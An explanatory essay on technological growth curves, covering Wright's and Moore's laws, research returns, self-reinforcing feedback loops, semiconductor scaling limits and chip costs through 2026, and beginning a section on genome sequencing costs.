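# Why some exponential technologies saturate while others compound, and where AI research fits

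## How improvement compounds and what stops it

Some technologies, called exponential, improve by a roughly constant percentage every year for decades. The best-known example is the computer chip, on which manufacturers have doubled the number of components every year or two over long periods. Genome sequencing, aircraft, rockets and batteries also had periods of rapid improvement, but their later histories differ widely. Aircraft speed levelled off, while space launch stagnated for a generation before improving again. Economists and engineers have long asked why such technologies diverge, and the question has become pressing for artificial intelligence because AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves them.

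Whether a technology saturates or compounds depends on the improvement measure, which is the quantity an analyst tracks over time, such as transistors per chip, dollars per genome or watt-hours per kilogram of battery. A technology can stall on one measure while advancing on another. For example, a car may stop getting faster but keep getting cheaper.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each equal period of time. At 10% a year, it doubles in a little over seven years and multiplies about a thousandfold in 73. The absolute gains grow each year because the 10% applies to a larger base. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line. A bend in the line means the growth rate has risen or fallen.

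An S-curve begins like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* points to a long line of work that fits S-curves to maturing technologies, including chips. The paper describes the growth in chip components as a trend that should stop only at "uncertain limits".

### Three loops

Improvement compounds only if a technology's present level helps produce the next gain. This can happen in three ways. In the production loop, making more units lowers the cost of each one, which raises demand and leads to more production. In the tool loop, engineers use the product to design or make its successor, as chip designers do when they lay out a new processor on computers that run the old one. In the funding loop, sales pay for the research that improves the product.

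In practice the loops overlap. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, mention an argument that production experience matters mainly because it leads firms to expect higher sales later, which gives them a reason to invest in research now. The production loop would then partly be a funding loop. BCG's *The Experience Curve*, an early account of falling costs by a management consultancy, says that costs do not decline as expected when firms restrict capital investment to projects with very high returns. The loops depend on investment decisions, so they can weaken if people decide not to invest.

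*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that arguably most technologies have some feedback of this kind. The difference between them is how strong the feedback is, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law is one of two empirical rules that describe how technologies get cheaper. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pace that later slowed to every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that this trend can be restated as an exponential fall in the cost per transistor, which makes it comparable with cost trends in other technologies. In this general form, Moore's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015) find in *How predictable is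 technological progress?* that many technologies follow this pattern, each at its own rate. The rule relates cost only to time and doesn't explain why cost falls.

Wright's law replaces time with production. Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane inspired him to plot the cost of each aircraft against its number in the production sequence. The graphs that he published in 1936 were straight lines on logarithmic axes. In symbols, if Y is the cumulative number of units produced and C the cost of the latest one,

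C = C₁ × Y^(−α)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit. Every doubling of Y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), and the resulting percentage fall is the learning rate. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 20% as a typical value, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32. For aircraft assembly, *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964) spells out what this means: the fourth plane needed 80% of the labour of the second, the eighth 80% of the labour of the fourth, and the hundredth 80% of the labour of the fiftieth. The same proportional saving that once took two extra planes ends up taking fifty. (Wright's own formula concerned the average cost of all units so far. In the worked example in GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the US government's audit office, a 10% learning rate and an average of $100 for the first ten units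 give $90 for the first twenty and $81 for the first forty.)

The effect can be very large. The B-17 bombers that Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. Mishina's simplest fit to the monthly figures gives a 27.9% fall in hours per aircraft for each doubling of cumulative output. The fit does not establish that practice caused the saving, because monthly deliveries rose from 5 aircraft to a peak of 362 over much the same period, and the larger scale could account for a good part of it. Wright attributed such savings to more proficient workmen, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that allowed less skilled labour. Mishina observes that this list nearly repeats Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory.

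Cause can also run from cost to production. If a product gets cheaper for some unrelated reason, people buy more of it, and cost and cumulative production then move together even though nobody has learned anything from making it. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gets around this by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the needs of the battlefield, not prices, largely set demand. Output also rose steeply and then fell, which separates the effect of experience from that of time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour per car kept falling. The B-17 fits less well, since its labour hours rose again to 21,357 by December 1944 as the plant cut back, and Mishina rejected cumulative output as the cause of the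 savings there. Lafond and colleagues report that his finding does not hold across their wider set of products. The production loop therefore seems to be real, but in this study, the best natural experiment available, experience accounts for only about half of the decline in cost and a general time trend for the other half.

In peacetime data the two laws are hard to tell apart, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that Y = Y₀ × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

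C = C₁ × Y₀^(−α) × e^(−αgt)

which is Moore's law, with cost falling at the rate αg. Take a learning rate of 20% and let cumulative production double every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, or 10.6% a year, and halves about every six years. A chart of cost against the calendar shows a perfect Moore's law, and a chart of cost against production shows a perfect Wright's law.

If the factories now hold their annual output constant, the next doubling of cumulative production takes 3.4 years, the second 6.8 and the third 13.7. Under Wright's law each doubling still cuts cost by 20%, so the annual fall in cost shrinks from 10.6% to 1.6% by the third, while under Moore's law it stays at 10.6%. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes, and it seldom changes much. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer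 and colleagues (2013) found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every technology they examined. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts. They reserve Wright's law for policy questions, such as what would happen if a government bought more of something, and only if experience does lower cost.

The same algebra gives the condition for the production loop to sustain itself. Suppose that prices follow costs and that a 1% price cut raises annual sales by e%. Annual production is then proportional to Y^(αe), and cumulative production can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if α × e is at least 1. At a learning rate of 20%, a 1% price cut must therefore raise annual sales by at least 3.1%. Few products have buyers that responsive. With a weaker response, the loop still helps, but the growth rate falls unless rising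 incomes, new uses or subsidies add demand.

### The research equation

Production is one source of improvement and deliberate research is another. The usual way to model research goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 wrote an equation for the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to single technologies, including computing hardware, agriculture and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the methods for fitting it to data. It reads

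dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology on the chosen measure, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, R is research effort (for example the number of researchers) and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong losses of this kind.

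The exponent β is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, growth doesn't depend on the level of the technology, and a research staff of constant size produces constant percentage growth forever. If β is below zero, past discoveries make further growth easier. If β is above zero, they make it harder. Every doubling of the technology then divides the growth rate from a given research effort by 2^β, so growth stays steady only if effort keeps increasing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report this pattern in every industry they looked at, including chips, where doubling density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

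How much effort steady growth requires follows directly. For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In terms of growth rates, λ times the growth of effort must equal β times the growth of the technology, and so

growth of technology ÷ growth of effort = λ/β = r

This ratio, the returns to research (r), is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. (When effort grows exponentially, annual and cumulative effort double in the same time, so r can be measured with either.) Each doubling of the technology requires only 15% more effort than the last if r = 5, but four times as much if r = 0.5.

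If effort stays constant and r = 5, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take about 20 years instead of ten. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but growth never stops.

Values of r deserve some suspicion. Estimating r requires deciding which research counts, which researchers often cannot do. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not assemble a single series covering generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues add that in many data sets, no available measure of effort predicts progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The value of r also depends on the choice of scale, so an analyst who records the square of a quantity instead of the quantity itself will find an r twice as large.

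### When a technology speeds up its own research

Up to this point research effort has come from outside. The tool loop and the funding loop make it depend on the technology itself, since better computers save engineers' time and better products bring in money for laboratories. The simplest way to write this is R = A^k, where k, the loop strength, is the percentage rise in research effort that follows from a 1% rise in the technology. Putting this into the research equation gives

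growth rate = θ × A^(λk−β)

Everything now turns on the sign of the exponent. If λk is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. Dividing by β, which is positive whenever ideas get harder to find, turns the condition into

k × r > 1

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition in a more general form. Growth fizzles out below 1 and is exponential at exactly 1, which they call a knife-edge. Above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that growth speeds up even when all outside inputs stay fixed.

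The table applies this to a technology with r = 5, again with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, and with no outside growth in research effort.

| Loop strength k | k × r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15% longer | 20.2 years |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 7% longer | 13.9 years |
| 0.2 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |

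At k = 0.1, the technology gets through its ten doublings six years sooner than it would with no loop, but growth still slows. Feedback does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, though people often assume it does. At k = 0.3, growth accelerates, and after ten doublings it is twice as fast as at the start. Doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into the first 15 years. No real technology can do this, so before then either k or r must fall, or the equation must stop applying. Cunningham and colleagues also expect this, and warn that acceleration may be a temporary "growth spurt".

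A loop below the threshold can still support exponential growth for a very long time if effort from outside keeps rising. Suppose that outside effort grows by n% a year and the loop adds to it. The technology then settles at a steady growth rate of

r × n ÷ (1 − k × r)

With r = 5 and outside effort growing at 3% a year, the technology grows at 15% a year without a loop, and at 30% with a loop of k = 0.1. A chart of the technology alone doesn't show whether its growth is self-sustaining or depends on growing outside effort. The difference appears when outside effort stops growing, because growth that depended on it then starts to fade.

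A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose a 1% better product raises revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more revenue raises research effort by 0.8%. The funding loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. One weak link weakens the whole loop. For example, software that halves the time needed to design a part will do little for progress if building and testing the part takes up most of the schedule. When separate loops act on the same research effort, their strengths add. Loops that work through something slow to accumulate, such as factories, obey a more complicated condition, but strengths still multiply along a chain. Squaring the improvement measure doubles r, as noted above, but it also halves k, so the product k × r does not depend on the scale an analyst chooses.

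### Adding a ceiling

The research equation has no upper limit. The logistic equation, which produces the standard S-curve, adds one. If M is the ceiling and g the growth rate the technology would have without it,

growth rate = g × (1 − A/M)

A technology at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of g, and at 10% of its ceiling it still grows at 90% of g. Its growth rate falls to half of g only at 50% of the ceiling, and to a tenth of g at 90%.

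A technology's ceiling is very hard to locate in advance. Suppose two technologies start at level 1 and would double every two years if nothing held them back, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The first reaches level 10 after 6.9 years and the second after 6.7, a gap of three months that ordinary scatter in the data would hide. About six years later, the technology with the lower ceiling is at 50 and its growth rate has halved. The other is at 90 and still growing at 91% of its original rate. An analyst comparing them at level 10 would have had no good grounds for predicting different futures.

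On some other S-curves, the slowdown is visible earlier. On the Gompertz curve, also common in forecasting, the percentage growth rate depends on the logarithm of the ceiling divided by the current level, and it drops by two-thirds as the technology climbs from a thousandth of the ceiling to a tenth. But nobody knows beforehand which curve a technology will follow.

Acceleration doesn't prove that the ceiling is distant either. If we add the logistic limit to the accelerating technology in the table, with k = 0.3, its growth rate rises until the technology reaches one-eleventh of the ceiling, then falls. When the growth rate peaks, the technology has fewer than four doublings left.

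### Hard ceilings and steepening cost

One thing that can flatten a curve is a hard ceiling, a limit set by physics or chemistry that no design of the same kind can pass. An electric motor that already turns 95% of its electricity into motion can improve by only about another 5%, however much its makers spend. A different design may have a different ceiling, so a long exponential trend can consist of several S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens.

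Steepening cost is a range in which further gains remain possible but each takes far more effort than the last. McNerney and colleagues show that this can happen without any physical barrier. In the simplest version of their model, engineers try out new ways of making a part, each with a random cost between 0 and 1, and keep any that beats the current one. At a cost of 0.5, half of all trials succeed, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. Each success still halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer, so each halving takes twice as many trials as the one before. If three interdependent parts have to improve together, each halving takes eight times as many trials as the one before, which gives a learning rate of about 20%, the typical figure in the data. The same mechanism therefore produces both Wright's law and steepening cost.

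In this model, designs whose parts improve at very different rates progress irregularly, because the slowest part comes to dominate the total cost. *Profit from the Learning Curve* describes a similar pattern in oil refineries, where operators quickly removed the easy bottlenecks and then needed "more and more capital and ingenuity" for the rest. Cost reduction eventually stops altogether if the population of technological possibilities is fixed, as *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* assumes.

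Rising costs and hard ceilings look the same on a chart, but they differ in how the technology responds to more effort. When each gain costs more than the last, progress ends once buyers will no longer pay for the next one. It can resume if research becomes cheaper, a new market appears, or a government decides to pay. None of these can improve a technology that has reached a hard ceiling, so its makers have to change to a different kind of design.

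## Semiconductors: decades of doubling, bought with ever more research

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny electrical switches that together store data and do arithmetic. Chips have improved at different rates on different measures. The number of transistors per chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, grew almost as fast until the mid-2000s and then stalled. Cost per transistor fell steeply for decades, but chipmakers now pay more to process each square millimetre of silicon, which offsets a growing part of the savings from fitting more transistors into the same area.

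### Moore's two forecasts

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the paper that gave Moore's law its name, was mainly about cost. Moore explained that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. But the share of chips that work, called the yield, drops as the count rises, and past some point this outweighs the saving. In 1965 components were cheapest on chips with about 50 of them. Moore expected this number to reach 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975, which meant doubling every year. He had drawn a line through only five points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the forecast.

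Ten years later the forecast had held, and Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better circuits and devices, which wasted less of the chip's surface. By 1975 the best memory chips had little wasted space left, and Moore thought better circuits and devices could contribute only one more factor of four. Since future growth would have to come mostly from larger chips and finer lines, he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

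The second forecast lasted much longer than the first. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). That is about 20 doublings from the 65,000 components of 1975, or one every 2.3 years.

### How shrinking made chips faster, and why it stopped

Finer lines also made chips faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when a transistor's dimensions and operating voltage shrink by the same factor. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) uses the example of shrinking both to 0.7 of their former value.

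Shrinking a transistor to 0.7 of its length and width cuts its area to 0.49, so twice as many fit on a chip. Its capacitance, the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt, falls to 0.7 of its former value, and the operating voltage is lowered to 0.7 as well. A circuit switches by charging the wires and transistors that come after it. With less charge to move, it finishes in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34. At 1.4 times as many switches per second, each transistor draws 0.49 of its former power. Because it also takes up 0.49 of its former area, the power per square millimetre doesn't change, and the chip gets no harder to cool.

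The result depends on whether the voltage falls as dimensions shrink. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) worked out what happens if it does not. The table compares the two cases, with each quantity as a multiple of its former value.

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
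| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

At a fixed voltage, every step doubles the heat that each square millimetre gives off.

The industry never followed Dennard's rules strictly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traces the history since the 1980s. Chipmakers kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it roughly in step with feature size, to a little over 1 volt in the 130-nanometre generation. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.) Power per unit of area still rose 30-fold, mainly because designers raised clock speeds by more than the faster transistors alone would have allowed. By Rieger's figures, it peaked at about 100 watts per square centimetre, more than a household light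 bulb's filament gives off.

By then leakage had stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate, the electrode that controls it, passes a threshold. Some current still leaks through below the threshold, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross. If designers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too to keep the transistor fast, and leakage then rises exponentially. The figures in Horowitz and colleagues imply that lowering the threshold by 80 millivolts multiplies leakage by ten. For a 90-nanometre circuit running at 1 volt, they calculate a best threshold of 182 millivolts. Another Dennard step would lower it to 127 millivolts and raise the leakage current almost fivefold. At the best threshold, leakage already adds about 30% to switching power, so the step would add more power than it saved. Dennard and colleagues reached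 the same conclusion about the fastest chips of 2006.

This is a hard limit for the ordinary transistor, because the energy that electrons get from heat depends on temperature, not on the device's size. Engineers did overcome a second kind of leakage. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes that large currents escape through the insulating layer under the gate once it is less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 chipmakers replaced the layer with materials such as hafnium oxide, which work at a greater thickness. From 2012 a new transistor shape, the finFET, reduced the leakage that occurs below the threshold voltage and allowed one more small cut in operating voltage.

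Accounts differ on when Dennard scaling ended. Voltage had almost stopped falling by the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, while The Shape of Code dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007. Clock speeds in personal computers rose from about 5 million cycles a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 billion. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors but used the new ones for extra processor cores, which speed up only work that a program can divide into parallel parts.

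Improvements in energy efficiency slowed too. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. Rieger combines speed, power and cost in a single measure, performance per watt per dollar. It improved by a factor of 7 to 10 every two years in the late 1990s, and by 2.4 to 4.7 between 2010 and 2017. Before the early 1990s the factor was only 2.9, so he suggests that the years of Dennard scaling may have been the anomaly.

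### Each square millimetre costs more

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive layer on the silicon, a process called lithography. The closest line spacing a machine can print in one exposure is half the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The best machines of the early 2010s used a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nanometres. Engineers had hoped to use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the 65-nanometre generation, but it reached volume production only in 2019, for the 7-nanometre generation.

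In the meantime, chipmakers divided the pattern of a single layer among several masks and printed them one after another. Density kept rising, but each extra mask required more processing. Using figures from Intel, Rieger finds that the cost of a square millimetre of chip rose by about 15% per two-year generation after the 130-nanometre generation, and by 30 to 35% after the 22-nanometre generation. If density doubles in a generation, a 15% rise in the cost of area still makes each transistor 42% cheaper, while a rise of 30 to 35% makes it only about a third cheaper.

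Fixed costs grew as well. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 in the 130-nanometre generation and $2 million to $3 million in the 28-nanometre one. Designing a large 10-nanometre chip cost an estimated $100 million to $300 million. A company that sells a million such chips must recover $100 to $300 of design cost on each, but one that sells 100 million needs to recover only $1 to $3. The newest generations therefore suit products with very large sales or very high prices.

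### Three loops in the chip industry

The production loop works largely through yield. When a plant starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of its output may be faulty, and with experience the faulty share can fall below 10%. A fall from 90% to 10% cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth of its starting level. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992 to measure learning in seven generations of memory chip. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices, market shares and an assumption about how buyers respond to price. The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10 to 27%. A firm learned about three times as much from making another chip itself as from a rival making one, whether the rival was in the same country or abroad.

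Little of this learning passed from one generation of chip to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it carried over in only two of the seven generations, and only weakly. A plant therefore has to do most of its learning again for each new generation, and its yield can never exceed 100%. Learning made each generation much cheaper to produce, but it can't explain why new generations kept coming.

The production loop was also too weak to sustain itself. Irwin and Klenow assumed that a 1% cut in price raises sales by 1.8%, a typical estimate for memory chips. At a learning rate of 20%, the same cut would have to raise sales by 3.1% for the loop to sustain itself. The rest of the growth in sales had to come from new uses for chips and a growing economy.

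Moore anticipated the tool loop in 1965, when he wrote that automated design procedures might one day turn a logic diagram into a chip without special engineering. Computational lithography is a later example. Features much smaller than the wavelength of the light come out distorted, so software predicts the distortion and draws the opposite distortion into the mask. This takes a lot of computing, which earlier generations of chips supply. Plants widely adopted the method around 2000. Rieger estimates that related techniques, most of which also rely on such software, roughly doubled the useful resolution of optical machines in the 2010s.

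The tool loop saved a lot of work, but not enough to keep up with the growing complexity of chips. With each generation from 28 to 10 nanometres, design cost per transistor fell by a quarter to a third, but the number of transistors doubled, so the cost of designing a whole chip rose by 35 to 50%.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Chipmakers paid for this work out of sales, and their spending grew greatly. Bloom and colleagues collected data on research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip equipment makers worldwide from 1971 to 2014. They divided each year's total by the average income of men with a university degree to estimate how many skilled people the money could have hired. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used the mix of patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors.

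Research effort in this sense rose 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues assumed that chip density grew by a steady 35% a year, which doubles it every two years. (The 35% assumes continuous compounding, as do the other rates here; the rise from one year to the next is 41%.) If 18 times the effort produces the same percentage growth, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Any slowdown in density growth would make the fall larger.

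Dividing density's growth rate of 35% a year by research effort's 6.8% gives returns to research, r, of about 5. Counting doublings gives nearly the same answer. In 43 years density doubled 21.5 times, while effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, which gives a ratio of 5.2. Bloom and colleagues list a β of 0.2 for Moore's law in their summary table and assume λ is 1, so r is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

The result depends on which research is counted. The first three columns below come from Bloom and colleagues, and the last is 35 divided by the annual fall.

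| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Annual fall | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's research, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All research by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
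| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The figure for Intel is a poor guide to the field, because Intel was a young company in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research. Estimates of r for the whole industry range from about 4.6 to 7.3. All the estimates would be too low if the data omit some research from the 1970s, because research effort would then have grown less than measured.

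An r of 5 is exceptionally high. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3, and one of their estimates for corn yields implies an r of 0.14. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly because research effort grew so quickly, not because ideas ran out faster there than elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips justified the growing expense because chips have so many uses.

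The economist Brad DeLong, in *Must-Read* (2017), objected to treating constant exponential growth as the normal case. He was responding to an earlier draft of the paper, which estimated that the number of researchers had risen 25-fold. By his count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first. He was not surprised that it would take 25 times as many researchers. On the published figures, density rose about three-million-fold and research effort 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971.

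Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Whether ideas are "harder to find" depends on whether an idea means a fixed percentage increase in transistors or a fixed number of added transistors. The objection doesn't affect r, which only compares how often density and effort doubled.

### Why chips did not speed up their own progress

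With r at 5, self-sustaining acceleration requires a loop strength k above 0.2. The tool loop did not reach that threshold, even though engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in money and wages, so when better computers help an engineer get more done, the gain appears as higher research productivity. Measured productivity still fell by 6.8% a year. Better tools therefore offset only part of the growing difficulty, and additional people and money had to offset the rest.

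If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor density would have grown much more slowly. With β at 0.2, the research equation gives a thousandfold rise by 2014 instead of a three-million-fold one.

The funding loop supplied some of the additional money, since better chips brought in more sales. Research effort grew by about 0.2% for every 1% rise in density. If better chips had caused all of that growth, k would have been 0.2 and k × r exactly 1, enough for steady exponential growth but not for acceleration. Some of the growth in effort surely had other causes, such as general economic growth and government support. Irwin and Klenow mention that the US government subsidized a research consortium and that a state-owned Japanese telephone company passed chip technology to domestic firms. If outside causes accounted for half the growth in effort, k was 0.1 and k × r was 0.5.

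Steady growth that depends on expanding research this quickly can't last indefinitely. No country's workforce grows by 6.8% a year, so chip research was taking a rising share of skilled labour. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, an r of 5 would support density growth of about 5% a year.

### The physical room that remains

Names such as "2-nanometre" no longer describe the size of anything on a chip. In the 2-nanometre generation made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, a memory cell covers 0.0175 square micrometres. A standard memory cell has six transistors, so each has a space about 54 nanometres across, roughly a hundred times the repeating distance in a silicon crystal. Transistors as a whole are still far from atomic size, though their thinnest layers are only a few atoms deep.

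Memory cells have nevertheless almost stopped shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that the cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation and was no smaller in the main version of the 3-nanometre generation. The 2-nanometre cell is 17% smaller, whereas two generations at the earlier rate Rieger gives would have shrunk it by 58%. Processors need a lot of this memory close to their arithmetic circuits, so it takes up a growing share of the chip as the logic shrinks.

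Energy sets another limit. Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient a processor could be with present chip technology. They start from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the heat released when one bit of information is erased. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that energy to hold a bit reliably, and a simple 4-bit calculation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. They then add leakage and the energy needed to charge the wires, which may already be most of the total. Shrinking wires barely changes their capacitance per millimetre, and better insulating materials could reduce it by a factor of four at most.

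The central estimate of the limit is about 200 times the energy efficiency of 2023 chips. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the industry would reach it in about 21 years. The estimate aims only for the right order of magnitude, and a limit ten times lower or higher would be reached in about 12 or 30 years. The limit applies to circuits that turn the energy of each switch into heat, as nearly all do today. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, could in principle exceed it, but would need a substantially different design.

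### Density, cost and AI chips in 2026

TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, N2 fits 15% more transistors into a typical mixed design than the preceding N3E process, and up to 20% more into pure logic. TSMC plans modest gains for the rest of the decade. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* lists a 23% gain in logic density over N2 for the A14 process in 2028, and a further 6% for A13 in 2029. Another process, A16, has been delayed to 2027 and adds at most 10% to the density of an N2 variant.

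Together, the steps to A13 raise logic density by 30% in three to four years, or 7 to 8% a year. At that pace, density doubles every nine or ten years. If r were 5, this growth would require research effort to rise by only about 1.5% a year. Unless the industry's research has almost stopped growing, r for density must now be well below its historical value.

N2's 15% gain in density lowers the cost per transistor only if a square millimetre of silicon costs less than 15% more to process. If processing costs still rise by the 30 to 35% per generation that Rieger found for the mid-2010s, a transistor in a mixed N2 design costs 13 to 17% more than one made with N3E.

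AI chips have kept improving much faster on price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. The research group Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, this ratio grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. The performance figures are peaks from specification sheets, and real programs often achieve less.

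Density alone can't explain gains of this size. Much of the difference comes from specialisation, since AI chips devote their area to large numbers of simple arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve that purpose, that is about ten times the roughly 4,800 a bare multiplier needs. Designers can still reduce this overhead if they accept a chip that does fewer kinds of work, but they can't go below the multiplier's own transistor count.

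## Genome sequencing: a sudden fall in cost, then a slower one

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and sequencing it means reading the order of its bases, the four kinds of chemical unit that carry genetic information. A human genome has about three billion bases. The usual measure of progress is the cost of sequencing one genome, which fell from $95 million in September 2001 to about $540 in May 2022. For four of those years the cost halved every five months, much faster than chips have ever improved. It then fell more slowly than it would have under Moore's law.

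### What the cost series counts

The figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which collected regular cost reports from the sequencing centres it funds. They include labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the price of the machines, spread over three years. They exclude quality checks, the development of new technology and most later analysis, such as identifying and interpreting a person's genetic variants. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes, so they understate the fall in real terms.

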